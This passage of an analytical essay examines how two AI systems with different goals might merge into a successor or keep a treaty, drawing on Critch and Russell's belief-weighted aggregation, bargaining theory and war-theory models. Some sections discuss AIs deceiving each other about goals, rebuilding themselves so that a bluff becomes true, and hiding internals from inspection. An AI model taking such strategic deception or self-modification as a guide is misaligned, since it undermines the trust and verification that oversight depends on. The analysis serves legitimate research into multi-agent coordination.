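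If the two AIs stay separate, each will try its own combination. Each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than the 2 it would get by keeping its dollar. If they merge into a successor with the average of their beliefs, the successor will give each combination a 45 percent chance. Trying one is worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the successor tries neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

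An unequal average doesn't help. The successor would try A's combination if A's beliefs made up more than about 74 percent of the average, but it would then ignore B's.

### Weights that follow the evidence

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what an efficient successor does instead. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Neither cares what color it is.

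Suppose the robot will give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. But a robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. Once it sees the cake, there is no disagreement left about the color, and its weights rank the options the same way for a red cake as for a green one. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake and each gets 20. Outside that range, it gives everything to one of them. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could choose between them by color, but either Alice or Bob would still expect no more than 20.

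An efficient robot has to change the weights as it learns. Suppose it has taken actions *a* and made observations *o*. Critch and Russell prove that its next action must maximize

*w*<sub>A</sub>·*P*<sub>A</sub>(*o* | *a*)·*E*<sub>A</sub>[*U*<sub>A</sub>] + *w*<sub>B</sub>·*P*<sub>B</sub>(*o* | *a*)·*E*<sub>B</sub>[*U*<sub>B</sub>].

The *w*s are the weights the parties agreed on at the start. *P*<sub>A</sub>(*o* | *a*) is the probability A originally assigned to those observations, given those actions. *E*<sub>A</sub>[*U*<sub>A</sub>] is A's expected utility according to A's own beliefs, updated on what the robot has seen. So the robot calculates each party's expected utility from that party's own beliefs, and multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what happened.

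If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. Any starting weight on Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82 produces the same bet. If the two had agreed about the color, the ratio of their weights would have stayed fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

In the locked safe example, using each party's own beliefs is enough. If each AI keeps the contents when its own combination opens the safe, the successor values each attempt at 2.7 and tries both combinations.

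The proof starts from the fungibility theorem, which still holds when each party calculates its expected utility with its own beliefs. Every efficient policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum of those expectations. Suppose a hidden coin flip has already decided whether the world works as A believes and only A's utility counts, or it works as B believes and only B's utility counts. The weights are the odds of the coin. An ordinary expected utility maximizer in this world would maximize the same sum, and it would gradually learn from its observations how the coin had landed. Its updated odds are the changing weights. Critch (2017) remarks in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that to a person who reasoned this way, settling the bet might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

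In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested a small agent of this kind on a simulated frozen lake. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves would always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice would send a fifth of its moves astray. On a lake where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. It turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves, which had a probability of only 17 percent under the second party's beliefs.

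On a slippery lake, the agent's first move took it in an unintended direction. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. A party that enters such a merger should therefore avoid being certain of anything it might be wrong about. Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party would expect at each step, because a party may be tempted to end the cooperation if its prospects collapse, as the first party's did after one move on the slippery lake.

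### A bet in place of a coin toss

Suppose two parties with linear utilities each value the whole of a resource at 1, and one is 90 percent confident that an event will happen while the other is 90 percent confident that it won't. A coin toss for the resource or an even split is worth 0.5 to each. Giving the resource to whoever turns out to be right is worth 0.9 to each party according to its own beliefs.

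The arithmetic is the same as for sorting, because "the cake if it is red" and "the cake if it is green" act as two different goods, and each party values its favorite nine times as much as the other good. Any starting weight between 0.1 and 0.9 selects the bet, whereas linear parties who agree about everything must set their weights exactly equal to avoid a corner solution. If the betting parties are only 51 percent confident, the bet is worth 0.51 and the range shrinks to 0.49 to 0.51.

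The paperclip AI and the staple AI could also choose the successor's goal with a bet. If they disagree strongly about whether some event unrelated to paperclips or staples will happen, each would rather base the choice on that event than on a fair coin toss.

A bet settled by Critch and Russell's rule is also safer than a coin toss after the merger, because the successor can't gain by rigging the bet. If the robot painted the cake red, Alice and Bob would both predict a red cake given that action, so the weights wouldn't change. A greater danger is that the loser might abandon the contract. Critch and Russell note that the parties must remain willing to uphold it after it has settled their bets.

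### Whether both parties really gain

Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) illustrates this problem with two trades that have identical equations. In the first, two people each own an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas and the other has the opposite taste, so they swap. In the second, two people each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the chance is 2/3, and the other thinks it is 1/3. Both trades leave everyone better off according to their own tastes and beliefs. But at least one of the bettors has the wrong probability, whereas neither person swapping fruit is mistaken about what they like.

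*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) calls this kind of agreement spurious. Mongin imagines a poor, traditional country that could build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbor. Some of its people want the bridge because they dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact. Everyone favors the bridge, but Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside organization no reason to fund it, because the organization has only the people's reasons to go on, and those conflict.

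Agreement on how to make decisions can also be spurious, and this case is closer to a merger. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two groups that disagree about an amendment. Each believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side, so both support a two-thirds rule. Similarly, two AIs might welcome a successor with changing weights because each expects the weights to shift in its favor.

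If a group's agent must have a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, it can't respect every unanimous preference of members who disagree about both, except in degenerate cases such as letting one member dictate. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) keeps the single agent but requires it to respect unanimity only where the members' beliefs agree. The agent must then average both their utilities and their probabilities. Dai's AIs refused to build this kind of successor. Critch's successor respects unanimity everywhere, but it has no single probability for the color of the cake.

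Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a test that allows some deals between people who disagree. Everyone involved must prefer the deal, and there must be some belief that they could all share and still prefer it. The oil bet fails this test. A start-up investment passes, even though the founder sees a 90 percent chance of success and the investor only 30 percent, because both would want the deal if the investor also believed the chance was 90 percent.

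Alice and Bob's bet fails the test when the alternative is an even split, because Alice prefers the bet only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. The table shows why this matters.

| Plan | Each expects, by own beliefs | Each expects if red and green are equally likely | Actual total, whatever the color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Fair coin toss | 15 | 15 | 30 |
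| Bet on the color | 27 | 15 | 30 |

The bet is certain to lower the total by 10, although each person expects to gain 7. With linear utilities, the bet would leave the total unchanged and only move cake from one person to the other.

The locked safe example also fails, because no single belief makes both attempts worthwhile. Each combination would need more than a 2/3 chance of being right, and they can't both have that. The averaged successor that Dai's AIs rejected would have saved them from a joint mistake, because the two dollars are worth 4 in total and the safe's contents are worth at most 3.

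The verdict can change if the parties would otherwise fight. In the earlier example, fighting over a resource was worth 0.48 to one party with linear utility and 0.32 to the other. Both would do better with a bet on an event they both considered 50 percent likely, so the bet passes the test. Their disagreement makes the deal look better than it is, but they do gain by avoiding the fight.

One reply is that the objection addresses a different question. Mongin asks what an outside observer should endorse, and he allows that a unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate even when the voters' aims conflict. Two AIs planning a merger need each other's consent, and Alice won't accept an expected 20 instead of 27 just because she or Bob must be wrong, since she thinks Bob is. This reply seems decisive as a prediction about which mergers the parties would agree to, but it gives nobody else a reason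 to welcome their bets.

Another reply is that probabilities can't be wrong in the relevant sense. On this view, an agent's probabilities and utilities are just two parts of a mathematical description of its choices, so the oil bet is no more suspect than the fruit swap. Gilboa and colleagues grant that the view is coherent, but point out that people ask experts for probabilities and revise them when they get new information, which they don't do with tastes.

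The objection can also be applied too broadly. Mongin extends it to cases without uncertainty, where two groups support the same bridge because they value different effects of it. That would count against many ordinary compromises, including the hybrids that let one use of a resource serve two goals. Gilboa and colleagues accept such agreements, which seems right because each party gets something it wants.

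### Sharing evidence before the merger

The parties may disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob both started out thinking red and green were equally likely. Alice then saw a clue that favored red by nine to one, and Bob saw an independent clue that favored green by nine to one. If they show each other the clues, both return to 50 percent. The bet is now worth 15 to each, so they split the cake.

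Alice and Bob may not even need to show each other the clues, because Bob's eagerness to bet on green is already evidence for Alice. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents share a prior, and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. (Something is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.) Critch's theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. The parties must then have different priors, or fail to reason as Aumann's agents do. Gilboa and colleagues take the large volume of trade in financial markets as a sign that such disagreements are common among people.

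Averaging the parties' beliefs is a poor substitute for sharing evidence, even when those beliefs agree. Mongin gives an example in which two people each draw a ball from an urn of many black balls and a few white ones, look at it in private and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn was even. If a tenth of the balls are white and both people drew a white one, each thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the other did too, so both estimates and their average are 10 percent. But two is even, so the right answer is 100 percent, and anyone who knows how the draw works can infer this from the two estimates.

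*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) shows that the rule of respecting unanimity only where beliefs agree has the same weakness, because it can require a choice that everyone would reject after pooling what they know. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) points out that multiplying the parties' probabilities sometimes works better than averaging them. Suppose A knows that horse 1 lost a three-horse race, B knows that horse 2 lost, and each considers the other two horses equally likely to have won. Averaging their probabilities gives horse 3 a 50 percent chance of having won, while multiplying them and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives it 100 percent.

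Parties may still prefer to keep their evidence secret. If Alice alone has seen that the cake is red, the bet is worth 30 to her, and telling Bob would end it. Critch suggests that a party might accept a lower weight in exchange for evidence, but he leaves open how to arrange the trade. For example, if A has seen the combination written down, sharing that evidence would keep B from wasting a dollar. But B is 90 percent sure that its own combination is right, so it won't offer much until A has proved otherwise, and by then B has no reason to offer anything.

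## Treaties between surviving agents compared with a merged successor

Two AIs that agree on a deal must still ensure that both carry it out. Dai expected merging to avoid much of the work of negotiating and enforcing contracts, but mergers have their own weaknesses. A treaty that leaves both AIs in existence may require less trust than a merger at signing, but more afterward.

### What each settlement has to enforce

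| Settlement | What the parties must check | For how long | Who may want to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged successor | that it runs the agreed program and receives all the resources | once, while they build it | nobody who still has the power to |
| Randomized merger | the same, and that the draw is honest and binds the loser | until the successor has the winner's goal | whoever loses the draw |
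| Treaty over a partition | that each party keeps to its share and isn't preparing to attack | as long as the treaty lasts | whoever grows strong enough |

In the earlier example, a fight between Alice and Bob would destroy 20 of their 100 cakes, and she could expect 48 cakes from it and he could expect 32. A treaty that gives Alice 60 cakes and Bob 40 leaves both better off than fighting, so neither has a reason to break it while the odds stay the same. If they instead draw lots for all 100 cakes and Bob loses, he has a reason to fight, because he has nothing and could expect 32 cakes by fighting. Alice would have even more reason to fight if she lost. Both can foresee this, so a draw that leaves the loser armed is worth no more to them than the fight.

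Powell counts indivisible prizes as a commitment problem for this reason, and compares the lottery to binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute will prefer arbitration if it gives each about the same chance of winning as a court would and costs less. But if the loser can still go to court, the firms gain little from arbitration.

Alice and Bob can make the draw safer by handing over most of their resources first. If the loser then has only a 5 percent chance of winning a fight, they would still expect 4 cakes from fighting and nothing from accepting the result. A consolation prize of slightly more than 4 cakes makes accepting the better choice, and linear agents lose nothing on average by offering it. Such a prize wouldn't work for the paperclip and staple AIs, because 4 percent of the universe is worth nothing to either, so they have to hand over everything before the draw.

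### Building the successor together

Forum writers credit Tim Freeman with "secure joint construction", a way for one AI to prove to another what program it runs. Party A agrees to let a new machine replace it. A and B both monitor the machine's manufacture and see which program goes into it. A then transfers all its resources to the machine and shuts down. B doesn't have to work out whether the old A was hiding something, because the old A no longer controls anything.

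In a merger, the two parties build one machine instead of replacing each party separately. One forum writer described a process in which the AIs bargain over the design by any means of communication, build the new AI in a place both can monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut down. The writer claimed that the AIs could arrange this process so that if either departed from it, the other would benefit.

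Software engineers have a smaller version of this problem. People can read a program's source code, but computers run a compiled version, and it is hard to tell whether that version came from the source. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) presents a way to verify this even when the program is compiled on a machine the user doesn't trust. The method uses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that shield a computation from the rest of the machine.

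*Attestable Builds* describes the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which attackers broke into the company's build server and added their own code to updates for its network management software. The source code never changed, so investigators found the alteration only by examining the build machines, after many customers in industry and government had received the updates. Two AIs could use a method similar to the paper's to check that their successor runs the program they both approved, but they would also have to trust the company that makes the processor or supervise the manufacturing.

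Watching the program being installed doesn't help the parties much if neither can understand it. Ngo objected that secure joint construction works only when the program contains an explicit utility function, which the parties can copy into a sum. A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, and its goals may not be stored anywhere an inspector could find. A signed record might prove which training process produced the network, but it wouldn't establish the network's goals.

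Defenders of merging reply that the AIs needn't write their utility functions down. Each could isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes, and the successor could maximize a weighted average of the two outputs. They admit that the parties would probably have to look inside those parts to settle the weights. This is a large concession, since a weight means nothing until the parties have fixed the scale of each output. They add that if some AIs have easily separable goals and are nearly as capable as the rest, those AIs will be able to merge and outcompete the others.

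Ngo at first doubted that such AIs would be competitive, but then thought of human parallels. Companies have a fairly explicit goal, shareholder value, and they merge often. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because the interests of a royal family were much simpler than those of a whole country. He concluded that merging depends more on whether others can read an agent's goals than on whether the agent maximizes expected utility.

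That would put pressure on everyone else, including humans, to simplify their goals so they could join a winning coalition, perhaps before they understood what they wanted. Ngo answered that few agents want their goals simplified, so agents have a strong incentive to coordinate against this pressure. But they would also have to enforce that agreement without being able to merge.

### Making a false claim true

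Agents can use secure joint construction to prove what the new machine wants, but not what its predecessor wanted before the bargaining began. In Ngo's example, A demands extra cake, claiming it will be very angry without it. Even if this claim starts as a lie, A can have itself rebuilt as an agent that really does get angry, and the inspection will then confirm the claim.

Alice could get more of the 100 cakes by rebuilding herself to enjoy fighting Bob. Nash's rule originally gives her 58 cakes, halfway between the 48 she needs to accept a deal and the 68 Bob would let her have. Suppose she rebuilds herself so that fighting gives her satisfaction worth 10 cakes. She now needs 58, so the same rule gives her 63. If Bob does the same, he needs 42, and the only division both would accept is 58 for Alice and 42 for Bob. If both go slightly further, no division will satisfy them and they will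 fight, although their original selves would both have preferred a deal.

One proposed remedy is to base the merger on each party's original utility function, which the other party could reconstruct from training records or by simulation. A superintelligent AI might already have a good guess. Ngo doubted this, because the more intelligence one AI can devote to uncovering a deception, the more the other can devote to maintaining it. An AI's behavior when it was less capable might be informative, but a real change in its goals could look the same as better deception. He added that if the parties could discover each other's goals this way, they wouldn't need secure joint construction at all.

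That last point seems too strong. Alice might know exactly what Bob wants and still need some way to stop him from taking her cake. But Ngo is right that the construction process can't solve the earlier problem of finding out what each party wanted. For that, the parties would need records that neither could alter, from before either had a reason to deceive the other.

Another suggestion, from a forum writer, was that AIs might develop ways to reveal their internals verifiably on condition that the other side does the same. The writer recalled an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place. If a flock of geese set off a radar warning, a spy could report that no attack was under way. This kind of openness helps when both sides want the other to know the truth, but Alice is only pretending to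 be angry and doesn't want Bob to find out.

### Procedures that leave each party some control

Ngo's alternative is to choose an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning one in which each party does best by following the rules honestly. His main example is "I cut, you choose". Alice cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, and Bob takes the one he prefers. Alice gets exactly half by her own valuation, and Bob gets at least half by his. They don't have to report utility functions or set weights. If the cake is uniform, they split it evenly, which no merged successor could be relied on to choose.

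The procedure does less well when the parties want different things. In the example from "stratified utopia", one party values all nearby resources at 100 and all distant ones at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If the first party does the cutting and knows nothing about the other's values, it might halve each kind of resource. Each party then gets 50.5, although each would get 100 if it received all of the kind it prefers.

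If the cutter knows the chooser's values, it can put 51 percent of the distant resources in one pile and everything else in the other. The chooser takes the first pile, which it values at 51, and the cutter gets about 100.5. That division is efficient but heavily favors the cutter. The procedure also can't help the paperclip and staple AIs.

Ngo doesn't expect every problem to have such a neat procedure. For conflicts of values, he suggests a random ballot, a form of random dictatorship that passes over compromises in the same way. Voters do best by voting honestly, because a ballot only has an effect if it is drawn.

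A procedure also addresses Ngo's worry about situations that nobody foresaw, because each party can influence decisions that neither thought of when they signed.

One of Ngo's readers answered that two AIs planning a merger will insist on an efficient outcome, which they can get by maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities, with a lottery if necessary. Ngo replied with the example of a marriage in which each partner makes some of the decisions. If they can't always talk first, some of their choices will conflict, so the result won't be efficient. One partner could avoid this by making every decision with both partners' interests in mind, but the other would have little reason to trust this arrangement, since a partner with all the power has no incentive to stay considerate. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

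Suppose the couple could share a total of 1 equally, but conflicting decisions would waste a tenth of it. With linear utilities, each partner gets 0.45 by keeping some control. Handing control to the other in return for a promise of half is better only if the other is more than 90 percent likely to keep the promise.

Secure joint construction lets the two parties build a new agent to make decisions for them. If they can do this and understand the new agent's goals, they no longer have to choose between waste and submission to the other side. Ngo's case is strongest when they can't, and the existing agents have to make any joint decision themselves.

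### Why surviving parties may still fight

Apart from indivisible stakes, Fearon gave two reasons why states may fight when a peaceful deal would be better for both. They may have private information, or they may be unable to make binding promises.

Private information matters because each side has a reason to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to make real concessions to Japan because it believed Japan was too weak to attack. The Japanese had better intelligence about both armies, but they couldn't simply say so, since the Russians had no reason to believe them. Explaining how they planned to win could have spoiled the plan.

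Forum writers have proposed a way for AIs to avoid this problem. When A claims to have a secret weapon, B can make a binding commitment to give A a larger share if an agreed inspection confirms the claim. One objection is that A weakens its advantage by mentioning it. Another is that B may have to reveal its program, and with it its own secrets, to prove that the commitment is binding. One critic concluded that the parties would need a neutral arbiter in control of all the relevant resources, which amounts to building a merged AI before the bargaining can start.

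Even parties with no secrets may be unable to trust each other's promises. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. A treaty can fail for the same reason if attacking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose two equally strong AIs are dividing 100 cakes, each would lose the equivalent of 10 cakes in a war, and whichever strikes first has a 70 percent chance of taking everything. Each can expect 60 cakes from a surprise attack, so no division will keep both peaceful. If the chance is only 55 percent, any division that gives each more than 45 cakes is stable.

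Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 believed that striking first was a great advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thought that such advantages mainly aggravate other causes by narrowing the range of acceptable deals. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* is more worried, arguing that private information and especially commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war between states.

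A treaty can also fail because one party is growing stronger. Powell shows that peaceful bargaining breaks down when power shifts too fast for the gains from peace to make up for it. Suppose a resource yields 100 cakes a year, and a war would permanently reduce this to 80 and give all of it to the winner. B has a 60 percent chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth an average of 48 cakes a year to B. If A's chance of winning will rise from 40 to 70 percent next year, A will then be able to insist on 56 cakes a year, leaving B with 44. A patient B will therefore attack now, even if A offers it this year's entire yield. Both would prefer an equal division that lasted forever, but A can't commit itself to one. If A's chance rose only to 60 percent, B could expect 52 cakes a year and would stay at peace.

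A merger avoids this problem because neither party survives to grow stronger. The danger comes during the handover, when one party may have given up more than the other. Powell's condition supports transferring the resources in small installments, so that no single step shifts power by more than the parties gain from avoiding conflict.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories of this kind don't explain how fighting resolves the commitment problem. In the example with the annual yield, war resolves it by leaving only one side. If both sides survived, they still couldn't trust each other's promises. A merger also leaves only one agent, but without destroying a fifth of the yield.

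Powell adds that deterrence can use up so many resources that parties go to war, even without secrets or shifting power. Suppose two equally strong parties share 100 cakes a year, and each must use 12 on defense to deter the other. Peace leaves each with 38. If a war permanently destroyed a fifth of the yield but let the winner stop arming, each party would have an even chance of getting 80, for an average of 40. Parties that value cakes linearly would therefore fight, although a fair lottery that let the successor disarm would give each an average of 50. President Eisenhower considered a similar problem in 1953. He apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or dictatorship.

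### The price of monitoring

A treaty continually uses resources for defense, inspections and guarding the border. Suppose these use up a fraction *c* of the total before two equally strong parties divide the rest evenly, so each gets (1 − *c*)/2. With linear utilities, this is less than the 0.5 that each could expect from a coin toss for everything, for any *c* > 0. If both parties trust the coin and the handover, a linear agent should therefore prefer a randomized merger to any treaty that takes resources to monitor.

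With square-root utilities, the split is better until half the resource is gone. At that point each party gets a quarter, which is worth √0.25 = 0.5. More generally, for an agent with utility *r*<sup>*a*</sup>, the split beats the coin toss if

*c* < 1 − 2<sup>1 − 1/*a*</sup>.

The second column of the table gives this limit. The third gives the limit if there is also a 10 percent chance that the lottery will collapse and leave both parties with nothing, for instance because the loser reneges.

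| Exponent | Highest cost at which a treaty beats a safe lottery | If the lottery has a 10% chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 21% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 18% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | never better | never better |

Linear agents should prefer a treaty to a lottery when monitoring would waste a smaller fraction of the resource than the lottery's chance of failure, so a small change in either number can reverse their choice. For example, a treaty that uses up 1 percent of the resource is better for them than a lottery with a 2 percent chance of collapse. Agents with squared utilities should still prefer the lottery in that case, because an equal split would be worth only 0.25 to each of them even if monitoring used up nothing.

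Concave agents have a better alternative to a treaty than a coin toss. They can form a merged successor with equal weights, which would divide the resource evenly between their goals without any border to guard. With square-root utilities, this is worth 0.71 to each party, while a treaty that uses up a tenth of the resource is worth 0.67. The treaty is then better only if the merger has more than about a 5 percent chance of leaving a party with nothing, for example through a hidden flaw in the successor. If the treaty uses up half the resource, that chance has to be above about 29 percent.

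The total resources a treaty consumes also depend on how long it must last. If monitoring uses 1 percent of the remaining resources every century and nothing replaces them, half will be gone after about 69 centuries. Parties that want to save their resources for the distant future therefore have more reason to merge than parties that can use their shares quickly and avoid most of this loss.

### A treaty checked only once

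A treaty may not need permanent inspectors if the parties can rebuild themselves. Freeman's method proves what program one agent runs, so Alice and Bob could each agree to be replaced by a machine with the same goal and a rule against taking the other's cake. The cake would still be partitioned, with one goal governing each share, but they would check both machines during construction, as in a merger.

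The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a related idea, program equilibrium, in 2004. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Tennenholtz let the players submit programs that can read each other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither can gain by changing it. This works even if they play only once, but the players have to know that the code they read is the code that will run. Joint construction could provide that assurance.

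But a rebuilt Alice would still want Bob's cake, so she would have reason to look for gaps in the rule. The parties would need to anticipate those gaps and prevent either machine from rewriting itself or building a helper without the rule. A merged successor has no such motive if its parents' utility functions were concave, because dividing the cake maximizes its own utility function. If they were linear, the treaty has the advantage, because a weighted sum can't protect a 60/40 border as a rule can.

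States can't rebuild each other, but they could jointly build an AI laboratory. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI points out that if the United States and China promised to share their most advanced AI models, either could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. It therefore proposes a joint laboratory that would be the best in the world, so that both countries would know they had access to the leading models. As in the joint construction of a successor, each side could watch the work. But both countries would survive and keep their own laboratories, and the arrangement would protect them only while the joint laboratory stayed ahead, so they would have to keep checking that it did.

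### Treaties between galaxies

Distance makes monitoring much harder. Tomasik imagines a congress at the center of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Representatives sent from the edge as digital signals would take 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take as long to get back. The congress could send inspectors, but a galaxy breaking the agreement could destroy them, and proving this might be impossible.

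He suggests keeping a balance of factions in every galaxy, so that each can restrain the others locally. If one faction eliminated its rivals in some galaxy, though, the rest of the supercluster might be unable to find out or do anything about it. He thinks an agreement would be easiest to reach before anyone sends out the first probes. The parties could give each faction its own region or agree on a single compromise package for every probe to carry. The second plan prevents a faction from cheating by colonizing more than its share.

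Such a package could contain a merged successor, which would need no treaty with its distant copies as long as they all kept the same goals. But Tomasik doubts that complex, learning agents can reliably preserve their goals for billions of years. Agents in galaxies that can't communicate with each other may develop different values and eventually come into conflict. This could happen to the copies of a merged successor too, so checking its program once would be enough only if its goals stayed fixed.
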